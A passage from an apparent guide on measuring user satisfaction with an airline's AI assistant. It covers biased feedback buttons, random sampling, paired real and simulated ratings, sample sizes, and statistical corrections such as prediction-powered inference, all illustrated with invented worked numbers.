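- They are planning a holiday from home. A traveller whose connection has just been cancelled has less time and fewer options, so the trial can't show how he would rate the assistant's help with rebooking.

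## Collecting a small sample of feedback in real use

The airline has to ask some ordinary customers for ratings to learn how much these differ from the ratings given in its trial or by role-players. The cases they rate are its validation sample. A few hundred can be enough if the airline chooses whom to ask, but even a huge sample can mislead if it consists of customers who volunteered.

### Ways to ask

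Most chat products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which are easy to add, but few people press them. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), Nam, Salawa and Chandra studied nine weeks of use of a coding assistant at Google and found ratings on 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. They think people have little reason to interrupt their work to rate an answer. In *UXBench* (2026), Hong, Zeng and colleagues counted 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a popular Chinese assistant. Some people interviewed for *Feedback by Design* (2026) also struggled to put into words what was wrong with an answer.

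With a short prompt, the developer decides who gets the question. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sometimes asks "How is Claude doing this session?" According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, a setting controls how likely the question is to appear. Companies whose staff use Claude can also write their own surveys. Anthropic's *Create surveys for your organization* describes a card that each person sees once, at a natural break in their work, and a results page that includes the response rate. The exported answers include employees' email addresses, which might discourage people from criticising a tool their employer chose.

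The product can also ask users to compare two answers side by side, as ChatGPT occasionally does. This suits an airline choosing between two versions, but reading two answers is extra work. Hong and colleagues also point out that people normally see only one answer at a time, so these choices may not match their behaviour in ordinary use.

A follow-up survey reaches people after they have seen the consequences. The airline could email its one question three days after arrival, including to travellers who gave up on the assistant halfway.

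In a staged release, the airline gives the new version to perhaps 5% of travellers before everyone else gets it. It should pick them at random, because people who volunteer for early access probably like new technology more than most. It also has to wait long enough for them to travel, arrive and form an opinion before it releases the version to everyone. The two days OpenAI took to finish releasing its April 2025 update would be too short for that.

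Finally, the airline could set up a panel of customers who agree to give regular feedback. Panels can get very high response rates. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), 11 participants used an AI system in their work and submitted feedback 96 times in 111 conversations. But the panel's feedback would represent only the kind of customer who joins a panel.

### Why volunteers mislead

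Suppose 10,000 travellers use the assistant and 70% are satisfied. Suppose also that 1% of the satisfied travellers and 4% of the dissatisfied ones press a button.

| | Travellers | Share who press | Presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 7,000 | 1% | 70 thumbs up |
| Dissatisfied | 3,000 | 4% | 120 thumbs down |

Only 70 of the 190 presses, or 37%, are positive. With a million travellers there would be 19,000 presses and 37% would still be positive, so the larger sample would only make the airline more confident in a wrong estimate.

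The airline can't work out the truth from the presses alone. If u is the number of thumbs up, d the number of thumbs down, and k how many times likelier dissatisfied people are to press, then

share satisfied = u ÷ (u + d/k)

This gives 70 ÷ (70 + 30) = 70% with k = 4, 54% with k = 2, and 37% with k = 1. All three values of k fit the 190 presses equally well.

Comparing two versions by their button presses is safer, but only if k stays the same. Say the new version satisfies 75% of travellers, but its failures anger people more, so 6% of the dissatisfied press the button. It gets 75 thumbs up and 150 thumbs down, and its score falls to 33%, even though it is better by the airline's own standard.

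### Random prompts, follow-up and weighting

The airline can avoid most of this problem by choosing travellers at random when they open the chat, before anyone knows how it will go, and asking each of them for a rating. The result will still be off if the travellers who reply differ from those who don't, and they probably do. Suppose the airline asks 1,000 travellers, of whom 700 are satisfied, and 25% of the satisfied and 40% of the dissatisfied reply. It gets 175 good ratings and 120 bad ones, so 59% of the ratings are good. That is much closer to the true 70% than the figure from the buttons, but still too low.

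To correct the rest, the airline can follow up with some of the people who stayed silent. It picks 100 of the 705 at random and tries harder to reach them, perhaps by phone. In this example about 74% of them would be satisfied. It then gives each group its share of the original 1,000:

0.295 × 59% + 0.705 × 74% ≈ 70%

This works only if the silent travellers who answer the phone are like those who don't, so it is better to reach nearly all of a small group than a third of a large one. Those who answer must also give the same rating to a person as they would have given on a screen, but people are often more polite to a person.

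Weighting takes less work because it requires no further contact. The airline adjusts the replies for the mix of topics, just as it reweighted the role-players' ratings by task. This assumes that, within a topic, whether people reply is unrelated to how satisfied they are.

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested what happens when that assumption fails. They took about 10,000 AI answers on 18 topics, treated a good score from GPT-4 as a satisfied user, and simulated who would leave feedback. The true share of satisfied users was 62.5%. When the chance of leaving feedback depended only on the topic, the raw average was off by 2.5 percentage points, and weighting cut the error to 0.2 points. When dissatisfied users were also up to ten times more likely to respond, the raw average was off by 36 points and the weighted average by 25.

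Morandi and Viswanathan's preferred method adds assumptions about how often people respond and how much more likely dissatisfied users are to do so. Its estimate came within 8 points of the true value, though its 95% interval ran from 38% to 72%. The test somewhat favoured the method because the method assumed that satisfied users typically respond about 7% of the time, and the simulation drew their response rates from a range centred on the same figure. Morandi and Viswanathan say that an operator can read such facts off its feedback dashboard, but the dashboard shows only u and d. An airline that wants to know k has to ask some of the people who didn't press anything.

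### Reading satisfaction from the conversation

Users also give feedback without meaning to, by thanking the assistant, correcting it or asking the same thing again. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, built an early system for turning such remarks into training data:

1. GPT-4 reads each user's messages and looks for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request to revise the answer.
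2. When a user is dissatisfied, GPT-4 summarises what he seems to have wanted.
3. A model writes a new answer that follows the summary.
4. The new answer becomes the preferred one in a training pair, and in the main version the answer that drew the complaint becomes the rejected one.

The complaint is real, but the user never saw the new answer, so nobody knows whether he would have preferred it.

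Shi and colleagues found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in about 12.8% of nearly 149,000 conversations of more than one turn. That is far more feedback than buttons provide, but it has the same bias, with 13,582 conversations showing signs of dissatisfaction and only 5,447 showing satisfaction. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in just 1.25% of users' messages, because satisfied people often simply leave.

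The airline can't count silence as satisfaction, because unhappy people also leave. Hong and colleagues looked at 2,000 complaints and found that more than 83% of the conversations ended as soon as the assistant made a poor attempt to fix the problem.

What users write next is also hard to interpret. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could use people's messages to identify the ChatGPT answers they had marked as dissatisfying in 107 conversations. They measured the average share of flagged messages that were correct. The best methods scored about 33%, compared with 17.8% for random flagging. One dissatisfied user had written only "SHORTER", which is easier to recognise as a complaint after reading his previous request. A complaint may also have little to do with the quality of the answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025)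 considers badly written requests and refusals as other possible causes. A traveller might also be angry about an airline's refund policy even though the assistant explained it well.

I would use these signals to find conversations worth reading, not to estimate how many travellers are satisfied. Nam and colleagues recommend roughly this for their own method, which found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns. The remarks still contain useful information. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that language models resolved 9% to 32% more cases when given the user's feedback, yet models acting as judges often preferred the answers written without it.

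### Careless answers

Real users have no obligation to think before they click. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to identify the careless ones in side-by-side comparisons. The developer takes the two answers from two different models, A and B, and A is known to be better on average. Then

P(user picks A) = ½ + η × (μ − ½)

where μ is the share of comparisons in which a careful person prefers A, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who always chooses carefully. If μ is 0.74, a careful user picks A 74% of the time and a random clicker 50%. Someone who picks A 62% of the time has an estimated η of 0.5.

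The developer can't work out both numbers from the clicks alone. If every user picks A 60% of the time, A might be slightly better and everyone might be careful (μ = 0.6, η = 1), or A might always be better and most clicks might be random (μ = 1, η = 0.2). Cai and Li therefore suggest first estimating μ by having experts judge a few dozen comparisons. An algorithm then estimates each user's attentiveness, and the developer drops the users who score lowest.

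With μ at 0.74, a model trained on all the choices beat the untrained model in 60% of comparisons, and one trained only on choices from the most attentive 80% of users beat the untrained model in 64%. Filtering made no difference when both answers came from the same model, because careful and careless users then look identical. But all 400 users were simulated, and the careless ones clicked at random, as the formula assumes.

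The method also can't distinguish a careless user from one with unusual taste. A traveller who sincerely prefers B's short answers half the time would look like a random clicker. Excluding him may be acceptable when collecting training data, but a validation sample should represent all customers. The method also needs many comparisons from each person (the simulated users made 50), and few travellers use an airline's assistant that often. The airline would do better to keep everyone in the sample and check whether removing very fast clicks changes the result.

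### Pairing real and simulated judgements

The airline now has real and simulated ratings, but they are for different conversations, so any difference between them could arise because one group rated easier conversations. A paired sample avoids this problem by collecting both ratings for each conversation. The airline takes a random set of conversations that travellers have rated, removes personal details, and gives them to the people whose judgement it wants to check. These people answer the same question on the same scale without seeing the traveller's rating.

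Pairing is straightforward for third-party ratings. Meta did this by showing crowdworkers messages that BlenderBot 3's visitors had rated. A simulated user that only gives ratings can read the same transcripts. Role-play is harder to pair because a role-player can't repeat another person's conversation. The airline can write the traveller's request on a card and have a role-player use it to start a new chat with the same version of the assistant. Only the task is then the same, so some of the difference in feedback will come from the assistant answering differently the second time.

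Pairing also requires permission to show the conversation to someone else. In Claude Code, Anthropic first collects a rating without a transcript, and may then ask separately whether it can look at the session. If the airline asks in that order, it can check whether travellers who share their chats gave different ratings from those who refuse. If they did, the paired sample doesn't represent everyone who gave a rating.

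An imagined scenario can't be paired in this way because there is no conversation to re-judge, so the airline has to compare groups. It could compare the average ratings of imagined and real cases for each task, such as cancellations, refunds and lost baggage. Or it could check whether past releases that did well in scenarios also did well with travellers. Both comparisons mix the effect of imagining with differences between people and situations. They also provide little data. For example, eight past releases give only eight points to compare, even if thousands of people rated each one.

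### How many cases

For a paired sample, the number of cases needed is

n = (1.96 × s ÷ m)²

where s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two ratings, m is the margin of error the airline will accept, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. If satisfied counts as 1 and dissatisfied as 0, each difference is −1, 0 or 1. With s = 0.5, a margin of 10 percentage points needs 97 cases and a margin of 5 points needs 385. Halving the margin quadruples the work.

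An s of 0.5 is plausible. In the invented figures from earlier, 80% of simulated ratings and 64% of real ones were positive. If the two ratings disagree in about a quarter of conversations, s is just under 0.5. Without pairing, the airline would need about 150 travellers and 150 simulated judges to get the 10-point margin. The advantage of pairing shrinks if the two ratings disagree more often.

The number n counts finished pairs. If 30% of travellers answer the prompt and half of those agree to share their chat, 97 pairs take about 650 invitations and 385 take about 2,600. Because n also counts independent cases, ten chats with one frequent flyer provide less information than ten chats with ten people. Nam and colleagues sampled 372 users for 95% confidence and a 5-point margin of error, slightly fewer than 385 because their pool of users was limited. Those users produced about 36,000 turns,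 but the margin applies to percentages of users, not of turns. They had excluded anyone with ten or fewer requests, so the sample can't represent people who tried the assistant and soon gave up.

An airline choosing between two versions needs more pairs, because it has to know whether simulated judges overrate the new version by more than the old one. That means comparing two differences, each with its own error. The airline needs 193 pairs per version for a 10-point margin of error and 769 for a 5-point margin.

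### Which cases to oversample

A random sample contains few examples of anything rare. If 1% of chats involve a passenger who needs a wheelchair, 385 random chats will include about four such chats. In stratified sampling, the airline sorts chats into groups, or strata, decides how many to take from each, and draws that many at random. It has to sort them by something it knows before the chats are rated, such as the first request.

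Oversampling a group makes sense when the airline needs a separate estimate for it. The airline needs 97 chats about wheelchair requests to estimate the gap for them within 10 points. If those come out of a total of 385, 288 are left for the other groups, and the overall margin widens only slightly, from 5 points to 5.7.

Oversampling hard tasks helps less when the goal is a more precise estimate of the overall average. That estimate is most precise when each group's share of the sample is proportional to its share of real use multiplied by its standard deviation. If 70% of requests are hard, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and 30% are easy, with a standard deviation of 0.3, then 82% of the sample should be hard tasks. But this needs only about 7% fewer cases than a sample with 70% hard tasks would need for the same precision. A better reason to oversample hard tasks is that the airline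 expects role-players to be most wrong about them and wants to see why.

If the airline oversamples a group, it must reweight that group before reporting an average, as with hard cases in role-play. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), crowdworkers rated from 1 to 5 how closely a chatbot's style matched their own. Three outsiders then judged 20 conversations from each score. This guarantees enough examples of every score, but an unweighted average would count each score equally, regardless of how common it was.

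### What a sample can't cover

Privacy limits what a developer can learn even from willing people. The researchers in the genomics study didn't read participants' conversations, so they couldn't tell whether a conversation without feedback was outside the study or the participant had skipped the form. Removing personal details from a transcript is also hard. When a Claude Code user agrees to share a session, the software removes text that matches known patterns of passwords for other services, but uploads source code and the rest of the conversation unchanged. Before agreeing to share a chat with an airline, a traveller should know whether a stranger will read about his medical condition and how long the airline will keep the chat.

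Some conversations should be left out of the sample. Hong and colleagues used only logs from people who had opted in, and removed sexual, violent and otherwise harmful content. These precautions are sensible, but they mean the results can't show how users felt about the assistant in the excluded conversations.

A small sample is likely to miss rare harms. If the airline sees no serious harm in 385 random chats, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 130. In 2025 OpenAI had 500 million weekly users, so a harm that affected 1 in 10,000 of them would affect 50,000 people. A random sample would need about 30,000 users to have a 95% chance of including at least one of those people.

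For these cases the airline should search all its chats for warning signs, as far as its privacy policy allows, and have specialists judge the assistant's replies. It should also switch off the rating prompt when a user may be at risk. A traveller who writes that she is stranded without her insulin, for example, needs a call from staff.

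## Correcting simulated results with the real sample

Suppose the airline takes 2,100 travellers' requests from its logs and has a role-player bring each one to the assistant in a new chat. For 100 of the requests, picked at random, it also asks the travellers themselves whether they were satisfied. For the other 2,000 it has only the role-players' answers, and 80% of those are positive. The 100 pairs look like this (all the numbers are invented):

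| | Traveller satisfied | Traveller dissatisfied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player satisfied | 60 | 18 | 78 |
| Role-player dissatisfied | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The airline wants to know what share of all its travellers are satisfied. The 2,000 role-players' answers give an estimate of 80%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance from one sample to the next. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, which gives 78% to 82%. That interval does not account for the difference between role-players and travellers. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026), which used simulated feedback in 12 studies with industry partners, gives the same warning about its own intervals.

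The 100 travellers' answers give 66% with a standard error of 4.7 points, so the interval runs from 57% to 75%. These are the right people to ask, but the sample is small. All the methods below try to get a better estimate by using both samples, except the crudest, which uses no real data.

### Dividing by a fixed number

In the 1990s, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration proposed halving the amounts people said they would pay to protect nature, unless there was better evidence for adjusting them. In general, the formula is

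corrected value = simulated value ÷ c

where c is the calibration factor, the ratio of hypothetical to real values. A fixed factor costs nothing, and a company can't tune it to get the result it wants. But it assumes that people exaggerate by the same factor everywhere, which they don't. Stefani, Scarpa and Lombardi (2014), in *An Addendum to: A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, cite a review of 35 observations in which the factor ranged from 0.75 to 26. Halving the value would leave the first of those estimates at 38% of the real value and the last at 13 times the real value. For the median comparison in Murphy and colleagues' data, where people overstated by 35%, halving gives a figure about a third too low.

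For the airline, halving 80% gives 40%, which is far below any estimate the 100 travellers' answers support. Halving also can't help the airline choose between two versions of the assistant, because the version with the higher score stays ahead when both scores are halved.

### Fitting a ratio or a regression to the pairs

The airline can estimate its own correction factor from the pairs. Travellers were satisfied 0.85 times as often as role-players (66 ÷ 78), so the corrected figure is 0.85 × 80% = 68%. This assumes role-players overrate by the same proportion in the 2,000 unpaired cases as in the pairs.

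A regression uses more of the table. When the role-player was satisfied, so was the traveller in 60 of 78 cases, or 77%. When the role-player was dissatisfied, the traveller was satisfied in 6 of 22, or 27%. Applying these rates to the 2,000 gives

0.80 × 77% + 0.20 × 27% = 67%

The assumption is now that a role-player's answer says as much about the traveller in the 2,000 cases as it does in the 100.

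With ratings from 1 to 5, the airline can calculate the travellers' average separately for each score that role-players gave. This allows for cases where a role-player's 5 means little more than a 4, while a 2 means serious trouble. In a simulation in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), separate averages gave narrower intervals than fitting a straight line when the relationship was curved.

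A fitted factor is an estimate, though people often treat it as exact. The average gap in the pairs is 12 points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 21. An airline that reports "68%" with the role-players' small standard error leaves out most of the uncertainty in that figure.

Another mistake is to fit the correction to users' earlier ratings when evaluating a new assistant. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) describes two simple ways to adjust a language model's guesses about a user's ratings. One shifts the guesses until their average equals the average of the user's earlier ratings. The other keeps the order of the guesses but replaces them with scores distributed like the earlier ratings. Both can correct guesses that are too high overall. But if the airline used either to evaluate a new assistant, the new average would come out at or near the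 old one, however much better or worse the new assistant was.

### Correcting yes-or-no answers for mistakes

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have had a disease. Their standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, starts from the two kinds of mistake the test makes. For the airline, the "test" is the role-player's answer:

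- q₁ is the share of satisfied travellers whose role-player was also satisfied, 60 ÷ 66 = 91%.
- q₀ is the share of dissatisfied travellers whose role-player was also dissatisfied, 16 ÷ 34 = 47%.

If θ is the true share of satisfied travellers, the share p of satisfied role-players should be

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1) = 0.27 ÷ 0.38 = 71%

The standard error is about 10 points, twice what it would be if the airline had ignored the role-players' answers, because dividing by 0.38 multiplies any chance error in p by 2.6. If role-players answered at random, q₀ + q₁ would be 1 and the divisor would be zero. The formula can also give impossible results. The corrected share of satisfied travellers would have exceeded 100% if more than 91% of role-players had been satisfied.

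With this method, the airline learns that role-players miss more than half of the bad experiences, which is more useful than knowing that they are 12 points too positive. The pairs also don't need to include satisfied and dissatisfied travellers in their true proportions, so the airline could seek out extra dissatisfied travellers to measure q₀ more precisely. But the method works only if q₀ and q₁ are the same everywhere. If role-players overlook overnight delays more than other problems, and the 2,000 cases include more of those delays than the pairs do, the correction will be wrong.

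Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the same idea into a pass-or-fail test. Suppose the airline will launch only if fewer than 20% of travellers are dissatisfied. If exactly 20% were dissatisfied, then by the formula about 17% of role-players would be too. The test subtracts a margin from that 17% to allow for chance and for the uncertainty in q₀ and q₁. With 100 pairs and a 5% risk of wrongly passing a bad assistant, the limit falls to 11%, so the airline could launch only if at least 89% of role-players were satisfied. If it knew q₀ and q₁ exactly, 85% would be enough, but an assistant that satisfied 80% would still fail.

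### Joint models of stated and observed choices

Transport and marketing researchers often have a large survey about imaginary choices and a small record of real ones. Ben-Akiva and Morikawa published an influential way to analyse the two together in 1990, and Swait and Louviere developed a test in 1993 for whether two sources of data can share a model. The airline's version might be

P(satisfied) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−V)

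V = μ × (c + b₁ × hours of delay + b₂ × repeated questions)

The b's measure how much each problem matters and are the same for travellers and role-players. The constant c sets the general level of satisfaction and can differ between the two groups. The scale parameter μ, which is larger when answers are less noisy, can also differ. For example, if role-players answer carelessly, their μ is small and every problem seems to matter less than it does.

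This is useful because the role-players' many answers can show how bad an hour's delay is compared with a repeated question. The 100 travellers' answers are then needed only to estimate c and μ for real use.

Stefani and colleagues looked for differences in noise across 71 comparisons from 25 studies. On average, the spread of real values was 0.67 times that of hypothetical values, but some of that spread reflects differences between people. The noise itself, which determines μ, was on average 0.90 times as large in real choices, based on only 16 comparisons. Real choices may therefore be a little more consistent than hypothetical ones, but the evidence is limited.

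The pairs table alone isn't enough to fit this model. Travellers' satisfaction of 66% and role-players' 78% correspond to V = 0.66 and V = 1.27. Role-players' μ may be 1.9 times as large, or μ may be the same and their constant may add 0.60. For the 2,000 cases, the first explanation gives 67% and the second 69%, so the choice hardly matters. It would matter for an assistant that satisfied only 50% of role-players, because the first explanation predicts 50% satisfaction among travellers and the second predicts 35%. The airline needs real ratings from several situations to determine which explanation is right.

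The airline also has to check that the b's are shared. Suppose the estimated effect of a repeated question is −0.2 for role-players and −0.3 for travellers, and the effect of an hour's delay is −0.4 for role-players and −0.6 for travellers. Both real effects are 1.5 times the simulated ones, as a difference in scale would predict. If the real effect of a delay were −1.2 instead, no single μ would fit both effects. This second result is more likely, because a role-player reads the repeated question but never sits through the delay. The airline would then have to estimate the effect of delays from travellers alone.

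### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023. It needs no theory of why the cheap judgements are wrong. It starts from the average of the 2,000 cheap judgements and subtracts the average error in the pairs:

estimate = 80% − (78% − 66%) = 68%

The correction is right on average however bad the role-players are, provided that the pairs are a random sample of the same population. The standard error includes the uncertainty of both samples:

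√[0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 2,000 + (0.24 − 0.12²) ÷ 100] = 4.8 points

Here 0.24 is the share of pairs that disagree, and 0.12 is the average gap. The interval runs from about 59% to 77%, so the airline can rule out 80%. It could already do that using only the 100 travellers' answers, which had a standard error of 4.7 percentage points, and adding 2,000 simulated judgements made the estimate slightly less precise.

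A later version, known as PPI++, fixes this by giving the simulated judgements a weight w:

estimate = 66% + w × (80% − 78%)

Setting w = 0 uses the real sample alone, and setting w = 1 applies the full correction above. The best weight here is 0.47, which gives an estimate of 67% with a standard error of 4.3 points.

The other methods fitted to the pairs also start from the travellers' 66%. They differ only in how much they adjust that figure for role-players being 2 points more positive in the large sample than in the pairs.

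| Method | Weight on the 2 points | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real sample alone | 0 | 66.0% | 4.7 |
| Optimally weighted correction | 0.47 | 66.9% | 4.3 |
| Regression | 0.50 | 67.0% | 4.3 |
| Ratio | 0.85 | 67.7% | 4.7 |
| Full correction | 1 | 68.0% | 4.8 |
| Misclassification correction | 2.63 | 71.3% | about 10 |

A 2-point difference between a sample of 100 and a sample of 2,000 could easily be due to chance, so it makes sense not to multiply it by 2.6.

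### Why 2,000 role-players are worth 22 travellers

The real sample alone would need 122 travellers to reach a standard error of 4.3 points. The role-players have therefore saved the airline from having to hear from 22 more travellers. This seems a poor return, and the reason is in the variance of the weighted estimate:

variance = [V(real) + w² × V(sim) − 2w × Cov] ÷ 100 + w² × V(sim) ÷ 2,000

V(real) is the variance of the travellers' answers, 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.224. V(sim) is the variance of the role-players' answers in the pairs, 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.172. Cov is the covariance of the two sets of answers, which measures how far they move together. It equals the share of pairs in which both people were satisfied minus the share expected if the answers were unrelated, 0.60 − 0.78 × 0.66 = 0.085.

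With w = 1, the role-players' answers add 0.172 to the figure in brackets and remove 2 × 0.085 = 0.170. The full correction did worse than using no role-players because their answers add slightly more noise than they remove.

To find the best possible result, imagine an unlimited supply of role-players, so that the last term vanishes. The variance is then smallest when w = Cov ÷ V(sim), and it comes to

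V(real) × (1 − ρ²) ÷ 100

where ρ is the correlation between the two answers, Cov ÷ √[V(real) × V(sim)]. So the real cases can do the work of at most 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²) times their number. Here ρ is 0.43 and ρ² is 0.19, which makes the limit 1.23. A million role-players would raise the airline's 122 to 123.

At a correlation of 0.9, the limit would be about 5 times, but the airline couldn't reach that with these yes-or-no answers. Even if every satisfied traveller had been paired with a satisfied role-player, the 12-point gap would leave 12 pairs that disagree. The correlation would then be 0.74 and the limit 2.2 times. For yes-or-no answers, a large gap in level therefore restricts how much the simulated answers can help, even after the airline has corrected for it. Ratings on a longer scale don't have this problem, because the correlation can still be perfect when every role-player's rating is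 exactly one point too high.

For a limited number of simulated judgements, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the effective number of real cases as

m ÷ [1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N)]

where m is the number of real cases and N is the total. For the airline, this is 100 ÷ [1 − 0.19 × (1 − 100/2,100)] = 122. From simulations, Arawjo recommends using a language-model judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, where the real labels did the work of about 1.6 times their number on average. Below 0.2 he considers the judge too poor to use. The airline's role-players, at 0.19, just miss even the lower threshold, although they agreed with the travellers in 76 of 100 cases.

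Chen and colleagues show that for yes-or-no answers, the optimally weighted correction is as precise in large samples as any well-behaved method that uses the same information, so a different formula won't help much. To get a more precise estimate, the airline needs more real cases, better simulated judgements, or other information that predicts travellers' answers, such as the length of the delay.

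Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, derive a version of the limit for each type of case. In tests on eight benchmarks, combining several auxiliary signals was as useful as having 2.7 to 11 times as many trusted labels. But those labels recorded whether answers were correct, for instance on maths or science questions, and correctness is easier to predict than whether a stranger was satisfied.

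### The pairs have to represent the simulated cases

The correction works because the airline picked its 100 pairs at random from the same requests as the other 2,000. If travellers had volunteered instead, the 66% at the start of the formula would be wrong, and adding more role-players would not fix it.

The simulated cases can also be unrepresentative. Suppose the 2,000 requests included too many easy tasks, and only 76% of role-players would have been satisfied with the right mix. The full correction should then have given 66 + (76 − 78) = 64%, so the 68% would be 4 points too high. The weighted correction would be off by about 2 points. If the airline knows the right mix, it can reweight the simulated cases before correcting them. Zhang and colleagues give a formula that applies the same weights to the trusted labels and the cheap signals.

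Corrections that agree within one population can disagree wildly outside it. Suppose role-players test a different version and only 40% are satisfied. If the airline reuses the old pairs, it gets:

| Correction | Travellers satisfied with the other version |
|---|---|
| Ratio | 34% |
| Full correction (subtract 12 points) | 28% |
| Regression | 47% |
| Misclassification correction | −34% |

The airline can't tell which of the first three answers to believe, because the old pairs contain nothing about the other version. The last answer at least shows that something is wrong, since with the old error rates at least 53% of role-players would have been satisfied even if no traveller was. The airline needs new pairs to find out whether a correction can ever carry over to a new release.

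The airline also shouldn't use the same pairs both to adjust the simulation and to measure the gap. Arawjo warns researchers not to adjust a judge after looking at the human labels they will use for the correction, because the judge will then look more accurate on those cases than on the rest. Similarly, if the airline read the 100 travellers' complaints and rewrote the role-players' instructions to include them, the gap would look smaller on those 100 cases than on the rest.

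If the airline keeps asking travellers and stops only when the new version is ahead, the ordinary formulas no longer give valid intervals. Some researchers deliberately choose each comparison based on earlier ones, because this takes fewer labels when many systems are being compared. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a method for this case and notes that most earlier work assumes a sampling plan fixed in advance.

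### Tests on human judgements

Most tests of these methods in 2026 used a language model as the cheap judge. Chen and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models and pick the better one. They chose three pairs of models with 414 to 494 votes each and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the same answers. For each pair, they kept 10% of the human votes (41 to 49), hid the rest and used each method to estimate how often people preferred the first model. They repeated this with 1,000 random splits and counted how often each method's 90% interval contained the true figure.

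Without correction, the 90% intervals contained the true value anywhere from nearly always to never, depending on the judge and the pair of models. With the weighted correction, they contained it close to 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 points wide. The full correction's intervals were 35 to 44 points wide, and the misclassification correction's were 76 to 96 points wide, which barely narrows the possible range of 0 to 100.

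Chen and colleagues' list of methods omits the simplest one, using only the human votes. With 41 to 49 votes split about evenly, the ordinary formula gives a 90% interval roughly 24 to 26 points wide, slightly narrower than the weighted correction's. The correction made the judges' verdicts safe to use, but there is no sign that it reduced the number of human votes needed.

The judges were probably too inaccurate. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) also used votes from Chatbot Arena, and found that GPT-5.2 chose the same answer as people 68.34% of the time. If GPT-5.2 and people each chose the two sides equally often, the correlation is about 0.37 and the limit is 1.16. The study therefore trains a second model to predict when the judge will agree with people, and keeps only the verdicts where agreement is likely. An airline could similarly use role-players' answers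 about baggage rules but not about nights in the terminal. It would still need travellers' answers about those nights for an overall figure.

Results were better for translation, where the quality of a sentence depends less on the reader's taste. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) compared translation systems on six datasets in which people had scored every output. They gave the method 20 to 200 human scores and 800 automatic ones, and ran each combination 1,000 times. Uncorrected intervals from one language-model judge were narrow, but only about 30% of them contained the true difference, when 95% should have. Corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from the human scores alone.

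Gao and colleagues also calculate the saving when comparing two systems. With many automatic scores, the share of human scores saved is approximately ρ², where ρ is now the correlation between the difference in human scores and the difference in automatic scores. A judge whose scores separate easy sentences from hard ones, but not a good translation from a slightly better one, would save almost no human scores. The same goes for role-players who notice that rebooking is harder than changing a seat but can't see what the new assistant does better.

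A correction that is right on average can still give unreliable results with a small sample. In Gao and colleagues' simulations, when there were few human scores, the usual significance test could produce false positives more than the intended 5% of the time. They suggest a permutation test, which avoids some of the usual test's approximations but assumes that the differences are symmetrical. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system and won't report corrected results with fewer than 15.

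Skipping the correction is risky even when a judge's ratings agree closely with people's. In Arawjo's simulations, uncorrected tests on rating scales produced the most false findings when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers would normally call almost perfect. Suppose a judge matches people exactly except that it gives the new version an extra 0.2 points. Agreement will be high, and with little noise and thousands of ratings, the false improvement will look highly significant. A less consistent judge with the same bias would produce wider intervals, so the false improvement would be less likely to look significant.

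### When the cheap judgement comes from a person

Prediction-powered inference can use any cheap judgement and is equally valid whether a language model or a role-player supplies it, but the choice makes several practical differences.

Pairing is looser because a role-player shares only the traveller's request, not the conversation. This lowers the correlation and therefore the possible saving. Without pairing, there is no saving. If the airline estimated the 12-point gap from 100 travellers and 100 role-players with unrelated requests, the full correction would have a standard error of 6.4 points instead of 4.8.

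People also vary more than language models. Two role-players may judge the same answer differently, while a language model with fixed settings usually gives the same judgement each time. The airline can reduce the effect of this variation by averaging several role-players' judgements. Suppose the judgements of two role-players with the same request have a correlation of 0.4. Giving each request to three role-players would raise the correlation between their average and the traveller's judgement from 0.43 to 0.56. About 2,000 judgements would then cover 667 requests and make the 100 travellers worth 138, compared with 122 when each role-player has a different request. The airline would also need three role-players for each of the 100 pairs. Averaging reduces only the differences between role-players, so it would not correct a bias they all share, such as being patient because none has a flight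 to catch.

Some people also rate more generously than others, so if role-players complete several sessions each, the airline should cluster its standard errors by person. It should record how it recruited, paid and instructed the role-players, since a change in any of these could change the gap between simulated and real results. A language model's version and prompt are easier to keep fixed.

Comparing two versions is less precise as well. Gao and colleagues could score both systems' translations of the same sentence, which removes much of the variation due to sentence difficulty. When they used different sentences for each system, the variance of the corrected comparison rose by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset. A traveller can't go through the same cancellation twice, so the airline has to use different travellers for each version. If it collects 100 pairs per version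 and corrects each version separately, the difference between the two has a standard error of about 6 points, so an improvement of less than 12 points could be chance.

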